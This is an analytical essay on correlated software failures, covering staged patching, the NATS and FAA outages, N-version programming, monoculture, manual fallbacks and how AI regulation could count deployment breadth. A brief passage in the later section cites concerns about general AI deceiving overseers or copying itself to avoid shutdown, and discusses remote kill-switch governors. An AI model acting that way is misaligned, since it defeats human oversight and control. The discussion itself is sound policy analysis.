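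Delaying a patch to test it leaves computers open to attack for longer. Suppose 100,000 computers have a flaw, and attackers break into 0.1% of the unpatched ones each day. The patch has a one in 500 chance of crashing every computer that installs it. Patching all of them at once gives an expected 200 crashes and a worst case of 100,000. Trying the patch on 1,000 computers for a day first reduces the expected crashes to two and the worst case to 1,000, but attackers break into 99 of the other 99,000 computers that day.

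Waiting is better if a break-in does as much harm as a crash. If it does ten times as much, immediate release has the lower expected loss, and the supplier has to decide how much extra expected loss to accept from waiting in exchange for a lower maximum loss. A fast-spreading attack could also reach most of the unpatched computers during the delay, causing them to fail together.

The choice is often easier than this example suggests. An hour of observation, rather than a day, is enough to expose a faulty file like CrowdStrike's. Few flaws turn out to be urgent. Josh Bressers, of the security firm VulnCheck, counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 and found that attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them. Some attacks go unnoticed, and nobody can be sure in advance which flaws attackers will choose, but a supplier could probably test most patches properly and keep the fast route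 for the rest.

### Why the NATS backup failed too

The two NATS systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but they ran the same program on the same type of hardware. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the second system was there mainly to cover hardware failures and broken connections. It would have been useful in a fire, but the failure was in the program that both systems shared.

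The fault came from comparing two versions of one flight plan. The airline files the original, and Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, adds waypoints before passing it on. The NATS program searched the longer version for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace, and accepted a waypoint only if the original also included it. Eurocontrol had added the first three candidates. The program rejected the first two but accepted the third, Deauville, because the original contained the same code, DVL, for Devils Lake.

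More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another. This failure required a route with two waypoints that shared a code, one on each side of British airspace. The second also had to be near the exit point, and neither it nor the true exit point could appear in the airline's plan.

NATS and Frequentis told the panel that they couldn't reasonably have found such a rare case by testing. This is only partly convincing, because NATS's own design document required a way to handle duplicate codes. The programming was more complicated than Frequentis expected, and its programmers left that requirement out. Testing each written requirement would probably have caught the omission, even if nobody had foreseen a flight like the one from Los Angeles.

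Restarting didn't help either. A separate message system kept the flight plan at the front of its queue until the program confirmed that it had finished with the plan. Each time engineers reconnected the two, the message system sent the same plan and the program shut down again. Engineers fixed the problem by moving that one message to another queue. Frequentis estimates that its engineers found this fix within 30 minutes of hearing from NATS, but NATS didn't contact them until more than four hours into the failure.

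A small change might have kept the backup running. Frequentis agreed, with hindsight, that the designers should have stopped the second system from receiving data that had just shut down the first. They had let the data through because later messages can update earlier ones and a missing message can corrupt what follows. The program also couldn't distinguish one bad plan from thousands. A design that set aside a single bad plan for staff to check, and shut down only if several failed in a row, would have addressed most of these concerns.

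AT&T's backup processors had the same weakness in 1990. Microsoft did have a backup with different software, but Exchange Online couldn't use it.

### Programs written by different people

NATS could have paid for a second, separately written program. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently.

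*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities a specification for part of a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more tests and compared its output with that of another program that had already been through several million.

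Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 126 such tests, given how often each program failed. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Some students who had never met made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its numbers. At least two overlooked one of the ways three points can lie in a straight line. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem they had found hardest.

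Writing separate programs still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that an average program failed about 700 of the million tests, while two programs chosen at random both failed on about 13. Adding a second program therefore cut failures by a factor of about 50, compared with nearly 2,000 if the programs had failed independently. In a group of three, at least two failed on about 37 tests, so a majority vote would have been roughly 19 times as reliable as one program. However, six of the programs passed every test, so a buyer who could have identified one of them would not have needed a second version.

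The experiment used students and short programs for a single task, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other software. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works. Supporters of the method attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of these supporters had misdescribed the experiment.

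Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so programmers who never communicate still tend to fail on the same ones. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. The chance that one version fails on a random input is the average of θ, written E[θ]. For any particular input, two separately written versions both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

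P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs. This variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so two versions almost always fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose all programmers handle 99.9% of inputs correctly, but half of them get each of the remaining 0.1% wrong. On average, one version fails on 0.05% of inputs, and two versions both fail on 0.025%, half as many. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only one input in four million. Nearly all the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's results also come from the variance term, which reflects how much difficulty varies between inputs.

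Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended this model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. Their model replaces the variance with a covariance, which can be negative if one method is weak on the inputs where the other is strong. The two versions would then fail together less often than independent ones. This suggests that a company should have its teams use different methods, such as different algorithms, as well as keeping them apart.

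A different program in NATS's backup would probably have kept working. To fail too, it would have had to mishandle the same rare combination, and the students' results suggest that two versions usually don't. It's hard to be sure, because the duplicate codes were a difficult part of the job. The first team left them out even with the requirement in writing, so a second team might have made the same mistake.

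Nobody could have proved this beforehand, though. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming that versions fail independently in systems that must almost never fail. If two versions must fail together no more than once in a billion hours, a single test rig would have to run for about 114,000 years, on average, to produce one joint failure at that rate.

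Engineers can also use two programs to detect errors without assuming that either is correct. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that respond when their programs disagree: Swedish railway signals turn red, and a flap control system on the Airbus A310 disconnects. This works where stopping is safe, because any disagreement reveals an error, even if both programs are wrong. It would have done little for NATS, because its program had already stopped safely and NATS lacked a way to keep processing flight plans.

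Cost has always been the main objection. NATS told the panel that it uses different programs for radio and radar, where safety depends on them, but that developing, integrating and checking a second flight-planning program would be expensive. Neither NATS nor Frequentis knew of any other air traffic company that had one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program. But a second version would still have to be integrated and checked for safety, which costs money, and different models tend to make the same mistakes, so the cheaper versions may be similar to one another.

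### The monoculture dispute since 2003

For most organisations, variety means buying from different suppliers, because few write their own operating systems or security software. Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security specialists argued for such variety in *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, published in September 2003. They argued that Microsoft's dominance had made the world's computers vulnerable to a single attack. That January the Slammer worm had infected most of its victims within ten minutes, and in August the Blaster worm had spread through Windows computers everywhere. The paper suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry. Soon afterwards, Geer lost his job at @stake, a security firm whose clients included Microsoft.

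A limit on overall market share would not have prevented the 2024 outage. CrowdStrike had far less than half of the market for security software, yet its faulty file hit every airline in the Fortune 500. Geer and his colleagues were right to propose a limit for each critical industry, but even that can be too broad. An airline that splits its computers evenly between two products may still have to stop flying if it loses the half that tracks its crews.

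One reply to Geer is that running two operating systems takes more money and skill. An organisation has to train people on both, test its own software on both and install two sets of updates. A large bank can manage that, but a firm with one administrator would probably end up maintaining both systems badly, and poor maintenance also causes failures. Slammer used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier, so many of its victims had failed to install a patch.

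Another reply is that a mixed population has more flaws in total. Suppose each of two products has an independent 1% chance per month of a flaw that disables every copy. An organisation that uses only one of them has a 1% chance of losing all its computers. If it uses each product on half its computers, its chance of losing at least half rises to about 2%, but its chance of losing all of them falls to 0.01%. The expected number of failed computers is the same either way.

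Mixing helps if either half of the computers can keep the essential work going, because the organisation then faces more frequent minor disruptions instead of a rare disaster. If the work needs both halves, mixing doubles the chance of a stoppage. Mixing also gives an attacker twice as many ways in if they can get from any one computer to all the others.

*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) takes a middle position, arguing that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. For example, operating systems can load a program at a different place in memory each time it runs, so an attack that depends on exact addresses works on few copies. This costs much less than supporting two products. But it protects against attackers, and most of the cases in the table were accidents. Falcon, for example, would still have tried to read a twenty-first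 value that wasn't there, however Windows had arranged its memory.

Real variety limited some of the accidents. Cloudflare had two proxies and Microsoft had two gateway systems, and in both companies each system could serve its own users while the other was down. Geer's argument is strongest in cases like these. It makes sense to maintain such variety in a few critical functions, as NATS does for radio and radar, but not to require it of every office.

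### Where old equipment meets new

Differences between pieces of equipment can also cause failures, and the ground stop of November 2026 may be an example. Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026) reports that instability spread across 17 of the FAA's 22 high-altitude control centres at about 3:30 pm Eastern time, and that flights resumed at 8:15 pm. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but said the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. CNA's *L3Harris blames router 'incompatibility' in US ground stop* (2026) reports that more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers were disrupted.

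A technician from L3Harris had been installing a new device at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. The device began sending about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed older equipment elsewhere on the network. Controllers' radar and communications became intermittent, at times on both the primary and backup lines.

The companies and officials disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper wire to optical fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns Juniper, the maker of the new device, says the device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that the technician had tried to install it in October and given up. When the technician returned on 13 November, he didn't know that the fibre line had a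 fault, which kept the device from configuring itself. He forced the installation through, and the flood of signals began on a backup copper line.

Bedford called this preliminary finding a "bad installation", according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026), but he also described a design flaw that nobody had noticed until three things went wrong together. The next day, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed the configuration and poor monitoring of the network, and his department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). All of them have an interest in who is blamed.

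The accounts agree better on where the damage occurred. In an interview quoted in *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (Burke, 2026), Duffy said that the new routers had stayed up while the flood hit old Cisco equipment. A network of only new devices might have coped with the flood, and one of only old devices would not have included the device that started it. The ground stop is therefore a plausible counterexample to the idea that mixed equipment is always safer, although the official findings don't yet establish that incompatibility was the main cause.

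The FAA case is weaker evidence against Geer's proposal. He and his colleagues wanted alternatives that could substitute for each other, whereas the FAA had two generations of equipment on one network, where trouble in one could spread to the other.

Staged replacement deliberately creates such a mixture. If a fraction *f* of the routers are new, and any two routers are equally likely to be connected, a fraction 2*f*(1 − *f*) of the connections join an old router to a new one. With 69 new routers out of 3,600, that is about 4%. Halfway through the replacement it would be 50%. The FAA's network isn't laid out at random, but the number of connections between old and new equipment will probably rise a lot before it falls. Engineers who test the new device only on its own will miss faults that appear only when it is connected to old ones.

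The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked the sites in El Dorado and in Amarillo, Texas. If the network had automatically cut off any site that sent connection attempts at such a rate, the problem might have been confined to those two sites. The flood came from a function that the FAA has since switched off on more than 60 other Juniper devices. That prevents a repeat of this fault, but an automatic cut-off would also help against floods with other causes.

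### What it costs to keep a manual fallback

People working by hand can cover for a failed program whatever caused the failure, so nobody has to foresee the defect. They also tend to make different mistakes than the software does. But they are slow, and keeping enough of them ready is expensive.

NATS had seven terminals at its main centre for entering flight plans by hand, which staff normally used to correct the few plans that the program rejected. When the program stopped, the control system still held four hours of processed data. But plans change constantly, and NATS estimated that staff could keep up with the changes for only about two hours before it had to restrict flights.

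NATS and Eurocontrol limited traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11:00, then cut the limit to 60 at 12:20 and 30 at 13:00. Nobody reported a safety incident directly caused by the failure. The fallback kept aircraft safe by sharply reducing traffic, which severely disrupted airline schedules.

The panel asked what a better fallback would cost. NATS estimated that reaching 80% of the program's capacity would take about 200 more staff, working around the clock for the seven busiest months, at £10.75 million a year. It also expected them to make more errors than the program. The panel put the total cost of the 2023 failure at £75 million to £100 million. If the extra staff could have prevented 80% of that, they would pay for themselves only if such failures happened at least once every six or seven years. The panel accepted that the expense wasn't justified. That seems right, although the estimate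 came from NATS, which didn't want to hire the extra staff.

A cheaper improvement would be to find the fault sooner. The on-call engineer had to travel to the site, and NATS estimated that keeping engineers of that grade there at all times would cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel suggested doing so only in busier periods. Calling the manufacturer, Frequentis, in the first hour would have cost almost nothing. Frequentis might have needed more than 30 minutes, because NATS's engineers would have ruled out fewer causes by then, but there was a fair chance the system could have been repaired before the worst restrictions.

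Training is also cheaper than keeping people on standby. NATS had terminals at its second centre, in Prestwick, but nobody there had learned to enter a complete flight plan. If 50 people each practised for one day every three months, that would take 200 working days a year, or roughly one full-time job. This training wouldn't provide close to 80% of normal capacity, but it would help keep more high-priority flights moving.

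Software has increased the volume of work in some jobs so much that people can no longer do it all by hand. Reading every application for an average position in the pymetrics records would take 200 hours at five minutes each, so few employers could return to manual screening if their model failed. They could still have someone read a random sample of 100 rejected applications, which would take about eight hours. This would keep people in practice at judging applicants and might reveal good candidates whom the model keeps rejecting.

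## Counting breadth and sameness when judging whether a narrow AI can be contained

The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes that governments reserve their strictest limits for AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Systems with only one or two of these properties would face lighter rules. A program that sorts medical scans would fall into the same category whether it ran in one hospital or 3,000, even if one bad update could stop all 3,000 copies.

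Aguirre expects that AI with all three properties would replace people on a large scale and eventually escape their control, which worries him more than outages do. Narrow AI seems much safer to him because its scope is predictable. A chess program may make a move nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. This is a good argument about what each copy can do. He doesn't claim that narrow tools are harmless, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

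### Where copies could enter the tiers

Aguirre counts a system as strong in autonomy if it can carry out complex actions in the real world without much human oversight, as self-driving cars and trading bots do. Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks the system's developers never trained it for. A system is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins. His five tiers follow from these definitions:

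| Tier | Systems | Required before training | Required before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use, and may include a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case with guarantees, including a permanent kill switch |
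| RT-4 | Any model that also exceeds a computing cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

A *safety case* is a documented argument, with evidence, that the risk of major harm stays below an agreed level.

A scan-sorting tool as good as a radiologist would be in RT-1. A robotaxi would be in RT-1 or RT-2, depending on whether its driving counts as expert. The CrowdStrike file of July 2024 would be outside the tiers, because Aguirre defines AI as software that learns from data, and people wrote the file's detection rules by hand.

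No tier depends on the number of copies, even indirectly through the computing caps. The training cap is 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and copying a finished model adds nothing to that total. The cap for running a system is 10²⁰ operations a second. It covers the computation behind one series of outputs, so copies that work separately would seem to count separately. Even if regulators added them together, 3,000 copies that each used a trillion operations a second would reach only about 1/33,000 of the cap.

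Developers of systems with all three properties would also be liable for harm even if nobody could prove they were at fault. Narrow systems could stay under ordinary fault-based rules; Aguirre's example is the self-driving car. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he is affiliated with, likewise recommends tiers based on autonomy, generality and intelligence.

The proposal still allows a regulator to consider how widely a system is deployed, but doesn't require it. The deployment rules for RT-1 depend on "risk and use", which a regulator could take to include the number of hospitals relying on a tool. Aguirre also says in a note that some especially risky uses should move a narrow system to a higher tier, and gives the example of an AI expert in virology.

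### A rough measure of the ceiling

A simple formula can show how much the number of copies matters. It is an illustration, not an established method:

ceiling = *C* × *L* × *H* × *S*

Here *C* is the number of copies that can fail together, *L* is the loss per copy per hour, *H* is the number of hours until repair, and *S* is a factor for lost substitutes. *S* is 1 if each copy's failure does no more harm when the other copies fail too.

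Suppose a triage tool puts the most urgent scans at the top of the radiologists' list. When it stops, a hospital delays 20 scans an hour, and the repair takes six hours. With *S* at 1, a failure in one hospital delays 120 scans. If 3,000 hospitals get their updates through one channel and a bad update stops every copy, it delays 360,000 scans. If the supplier sends the update to 1% of hospitals first and catches the fault there, the tool stops in only 30 hospitals, which delays 3,600 scans.

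A latent defect raises the last figure back to 360,000 delayed scans. The first 30 hospitals run the update without trouble, the supplier sends it to the other 2,970, and the trigger occurs months later, as it did at Microsoft. Staged release therefore lowers the average loss much more than the worst-case loss. If 95% of faulty updates fail in the first group and the other 5% have latent defects that later stop every copy, the average loss per faulty update is 21,420 delayed scans, 94% less than without staging, but the worst case is still 360,000.

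*C* is the largest number of copies that could fail together, not the number sold. If five suppliers each serve 600 of the hospitals and their products share nothing that could make them fail together, *C* is 600 and the ceiling is 72,000. If all five products stop when one cloud service does, *C* is 3,000 again. *C* is how the formula accounts for sameness, and it is the hardest part to measure, because correlations from ordinary days may not reveal which copies would fail together on the worst day.

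The factor *S* matters when hospitals can help each other. Suppose a hospital whose tool has failed can send 15 of its 20 scans an hour to its neighbours. If it fails alone, it delays only 30 scans in six hours. If every hospital fails, none has room for extra scans, and each delays all 120. Then *L* is 5 and *S* is 4. The national total is still 360,000, but this is now 12,000 times the loss from a single failure rather than 3,000 times.

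Repair time in hours, *H*, can also grow with *C*. Six hours is reasonable if the supplier can repair every copy remotely. If engineers had to visit each hospital and could finish 50 an hour, the average wait would be about 30 hours and about 1.8 million scans would be delayed.

Quiet errors can be worse than outages because *H* includes the time before anyone notices. Suppose the tool keeps running but puts one urgent scan an hour near the bottom of the list at each hospital, and nobody notices for 30 days. That is 720 misplaced scans per hospital and 2.16 million across all 3,000. Releasing the update to 1% of hospitals first wouldn't help much if the supplier sent it to the rest after a week.

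A large total doesn't by itself show that a system can't be contained. With *S* at 1, each hospital has 120 delayed scans, and if its staff can read ten extra scans an hour, it catches up in 12 hours whether or not the others fail. When all the hospitals fail, three thousand times as many patients wait as when one does, but none waits longer because of the other failures. So I'd look at *S* before *C*. Hospitals can absorb a large national total if they recover separately, but may not be able to if they all need the same ambulances or help desk.

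The number of delayed scans also measures harm only indirectly, since a late scan for a sore knee matters much less than one for a suspected stroke. If one delay in 1,000 caused lasting injury, the failure in one hospital would probably injure nobody, while the national failure would injure about 360 people.

### Objections to counting copies

Counting copies could bring a lot of harmless software under regulation. Phone keyboards and photo filters run on an enormous number of devices, but they don't need a safety case. Multiplying by *L* removes most of this problem, but not all of it. If a broken photo filter wastes ten seconds an hour for a billion people, together they lose almost 17 million hours in six hours. A regulator who only added up losses might rank the filter above the hospital tool. The formula therefore needs a minimum severity, so that it counts only losses such as injury,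 loss of income or the interruption of an essential service.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues discuss a version of this objection in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. They warn that a test based only on a model's reach, which they define as the number of people who use it directly, could burden more companies and draw attention away from the most capable models. But they also give a reason to count users. A slight political bias in a widely used chatbot could shift public opinion over millions of conversations, even if each one has almost no effect.

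Röttger and colleagues also write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". This may be true of biased chatbots, but it shouldn't reassure anyone about hospital software, because their study excludes models used in infrastructure, healthcare and finance.

Whether people can contain a failure depends on where the system is used and what they can do without it. Breadth is therefore worth measuring even though it belongs to a deployment and not to a system, as some critics object. A triage tool could be containable in one hospital but not in 3,000, though its code is the same. A supplier's product could even become more dangerous overnight because a competitor went out of business.

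The complaint does raise a practical problem, because nobody has all the information. The supplier knows how many copies receive its updates but not how each hospital would manage without the tool, while a hospital knows its own procedures but not how many neighbours use the same tool. With open-source software, even the number of copies may be unknown.

A third objection, which I find more persuasive, is that an outage is very different from an AI that resists control. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, and the software did nothing to stop it. Aguirre is concerned with systems that might deceive the people overseeing them or copy themselves elsewhere to avoid a shutdown. Running 3,000 scan-sorting programs won't make them do either. If regulators put a popular narrow tool in the same tier as a highly autonomous general system, they would confuse two problems that have different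 remedies.

Breadth should be a separate test, and systems that score high on it should face different requirements. A kill switch helps when a system won't stop, but not when the harm comes from the system having stopped. A switch that turns off every copy at once could even cause the outage that hospitals fear.

Aguirre's own enforcement plan has a similar weakness. He suggests that AI chips in large clusters should need regular permission from a remote "governor", which could turn off a model by withholding that permission. This might be a good way to control a dangerous general model, but data centres also run narrow systems, and if the permission service failed, all the chips waiting for a new licence could stop together. He mentions that chips could require signatures from a minimum number of governors, so that several parties share control. If any three of five were enough, two could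 fail without stopping anything, but that protection would be much weaker if all five ran the same software.

Sameness can also make repair faster, as it did when Waymo restricted its whole fleet after one car drove into a flood. The formula can account for this through *H*. Suppose a uniform fleet of 3,000 copies takes six hours to repair, while five different products, each in 600 hospitals, take 12 hours each because their suppliers have fewer engineers. The ceiling falls from 360,000 delayed scans to 144,000. Repair would have to take five times as long as for the uniform fleet, or 30 hours, before variety stopped lowering the ceiling.

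But the expected loss is twice as high with five products as with one. If each product has the same chance of a serious fault, five products will have five times as many faults on average, and each fault will cause 144,000 delays instead of 360,000. A hospital regulator might still accept that to avoid the worst day, but a regulator of office software probably shouldn't.

The last objection is that nobody can list every shared dependency in advance. Cloudflare's own engineers had made its dashboard login depend on a product that failed in the same outage, so a regulator using a questionnaire is unlikely to find every such dependency.

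An incomplete list can still be useful as a minimum. Copies that receive the same update file can fail together, so *C* is at least the number of copies that receive it. Regulators could assume that similar copies will fail together unless the supplier shows otherwise, as a careful engineer would when setting the beta factor for two channels running the same code. Companies can also find hidden dependencies by turning off a service in a drill and seeing what else stops.

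### How existing law counts users and dependence

User numbers already matter in European law, but mostly for AI that isn't narrow. The EU AI Act has extra obligations for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and an annex lists what the European Commission must consider when deciding whether a model belongs in this group. One criterion is a high impact on the EU market due to reach, which the Commission must presume if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Another is the number of registered end-users. Reaching 10,000 business users doesn't automatically put a model in this group, because, as the European Commission's *Recital 111* explains, the decision rests on an overall assessment that also includes things like training data, autonomy and access to tools.

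These obligations began to apply in August 2025. They don't cover a triage tool, because it isn't a general-purpose model, and 3,000 hospitals would be well below the threshold anyway. Röttger and colleagues reviewed a draft of the code of practice meant to guide companies in meeting the obligations. The draft concentrated on dangerous capabilities and treated risks from reach as secondary.

The number of users is also a poor measure of how many people a failure would affect. Röttger and colleagues count only people who interact with a model directly, because otherwise almost everyone on the internet would be a user of the largest models. That is sensible for chatbots. But with ten radiologists in each hospital, the triage tool would have 30,000 users, and this count would exclude the patients waiting for their scans. A count of a screening model's users would likewise exclude the job applicants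 it had rejected.

The Act classifies narrow systems mainly by their intended use. It lists high-risk uses, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and has a separate category for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hiring model is on the list whether one employer uses it or a thousand do. Its provider will have to manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight, among other duties.

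When the Commission considers adding a use to the list, the EU AI Act's *Article 7* requires it to consider how widely the system is used or likely to be used, how many people it could harm and how badly, whether those people can avoid depending on it, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the result. These are close to the four factors in the formula. But the article doesn't mention whether the copies share a supplier or an update channel, so a thousand unrelated programs and a thousand copies of one program could look equally risky. It also limits the Commission to adding uses in areas already on the list.

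The Act's duties for high-risk systems haven't started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for many high-risk systems. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

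The same regulation narrows the meaning of "safety component", a term that helps determine which AI in products counts as high-risk. According to its introduction, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant only for convenience, automation or "service efficiency" does not. This reasonably keeps trivial features out of the high-risk category, but a provider's intention is a weak guide to how much harm a failure would do. Many of the systems in the earlier cases existed to make a service more efficient, and people came to depend on them so heavily that their failure was dangerous or very expensive.

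Financial regulators come closer to measuring common-mode risk. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and lets European authorities supervise technology companies that many financial firms rely on. The authorities published their first list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025. HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* counts 19 companies on the list. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

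To choose the critical providers, the authorities started with registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). These registers show how many firms depend on one supplier, which no single firm could work out alone. Supervision was due to begin in 2026 with about 30 supervisors, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. That is fewer than two per provider, which seems low for companies of this size.

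Britain has a similar regime. A 2023 law allows HM Treasury to designate critical suppliers and lets the financial regulators set rules for them, gather information and investigate (HM Treasury, 2024). The test is whether a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it (Compare the Cloud, *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). The same test applies whether the supplier's software is narrow or general, and whether or not it uses AI.

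The first four designations, of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies, took effect on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that these suppliers were designated because disruption at one of them could affect many firms or markets at once. More designations should follow, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

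Both regimes had designated Microsoft companies before Microsoft's email service failed in November 2026. Designating a supplier doesn't remove defects from its servers. Still, the outage isn't much evidence against the regimes, because the British one was four months old and neither promises to prevent every outage.

Both also cover only the financial sector. British regulators oversee only the services that a designated company provides to financial firms, so a hospital using the same cloud gets no direct protection.

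AI makes the registers harder to interpret. The European Systemic Risk Board study cited earlier warned that a small number of AI providers could become single points of failure. Suppose a bank buys fraud detection, document checking and customer service software from three vendors, and all three products use the same underlying model. The bank may look diversified if the authorities count only its direct contracts. To monitor AI concentration, they would also need to know which model each product uses, where that model runs, and whether the vendor could switch to another model in time.

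### Caps, staged release, reviews and fallbacks

Governments could limit breadth directly, or allow it and require protection against its effects. The table applies some of the options to the triage tool in 3,000 hospitals, with a six-hour repair each time:

| Rule | Delayed scans if the fault appears at once | Delayed scans from a latent defect | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360,000 | 360,000 | Nothing |
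| At most 500 hospitals per update channel | 60,000 | 360,000 | Copies on each channel, and what the channels share |
| First release to 1% of hospitals | 3,600 | 360,000 | Who is in the first group, how long the supplier waits, and what it monitors |
| A fallback for 15 of every 20 scans | 90,000 | 90,000 | How many scans staff can handle without the tool |
| First release to 1%, plus the fallback | 900 | 90,000 | Both of the above |

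A cap on copies is the bluntest of these. The figure of 60,000 assumes that the supplier updates its six channels at different times and notices the fault before it reaches the second channel. If the supplier updates all six on the same morning, the cap achieves nothing. If it has to wait between channels, the cap is a form of staged release, with a first group of 500 instead of 30. A cap might still be worthwhile if each channel had different software, but then the supplier would have to maintain six products.

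Choosing what to cap would also be hard. A cap on copies would count a spare laptop the same as an airline's server, so it would make more sense to limit one supplier's share of a critical function. A regulator would then have to define each function and find out which computers support it.

Mandatory staged release is cheaper, and Microsoft already requires it of companies that want to keep their antivirus drivers signed. The rule would have to specify both the size of the first group and how long it runs the new version before wider release. Suppose a fault appears only with scans from a new type of scanner, and each hospital currently receives one of these scans about once in 1,000 days. The chance that at least one of 30 hospitals encounters the fault is 3% in one day and 59% in 30 days. If the first group misses the fault and the new scanner later becomes standard, the software could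 start failing at every hospital within a short period.

Thirty days is too long to wait for an urgent security patch, so the rule would need an exception for emergencies. The regulator would need to know how often suppliers used it, because the rule would have little effect if half of a company's updates went out as emergencies.

The table has no row for a review at set deployment sizes, such as 100, 1,000 and 3,000 hospitals, because the review would only decide when the other rules should start and wouldn't protect anyone by itself. A small company with a tool in three hospitals could avoid most of the cost, and regulators would look again before a failure could affect the whole country. The review would need to estimate the ceiling for all the copies together, which retesting one copy would not do, however thorough the test.

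Röttger and colleagues propose a way to count the users of general-purpose models, and much of it would carry over to narrow systems. Any company with more than a set number of users, however small the company, would report each month how many people had used each model more than a minimum number of times. The authority would add up the reports for each model and compare the total with a second threshold. Once a company started reporting, it would continue until it could show that it no longer had enough users to qualify. Because nobody yet knows how many users most models have, Röttger and colleagues suggest starting the reports several months before setting the thresholds.

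They also note that a model's supplier may undercount users by treating a software company that connects to the model as one user, even though the company serves thousands of people. They propose that the company report its own users as well. The triage tool's users could be undercounted in the same way if a maker of hospital record systems built the tool into its own product and sold it under another name. They reject public measures such as downloads and news coverage, which show whether a model is popular but not how many people use it.

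Any fixed threshold gives suppliers a reason to stay just below it, or to split a product into two that differ only in name. Counting by update channel and shared code would make this harder. Reviews should also cover each industry separately, because a modest share of the whole market can hide one industry's heavy dependence, as CrowdStrike's did with airlines.

Proof of a working fallback is the only option in the table that lowers the maximum harm a latent defect could cause. A fallback works whatever the cause of the failure, even if it lies in a dependency that nobody had listed. Aguirre argues that a safety guarantee should consist of a number and a reason to believe it. A hospital can meet that standard for its fallback by turning the tool off for an afternoon, with extra staff on hand, and counting how many scans are delayed.

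The drill has to resemble a common-mode failure. A hospital that relies on its neighbours might pass easily when it is the only one without the tool, and then have nowhere to send its scans during a national outage. Either several hospitals in a region would need to hold the drill together, or each would need to do it without outside help. They would also need to repeat it, because staff leave and the number of scans grows.

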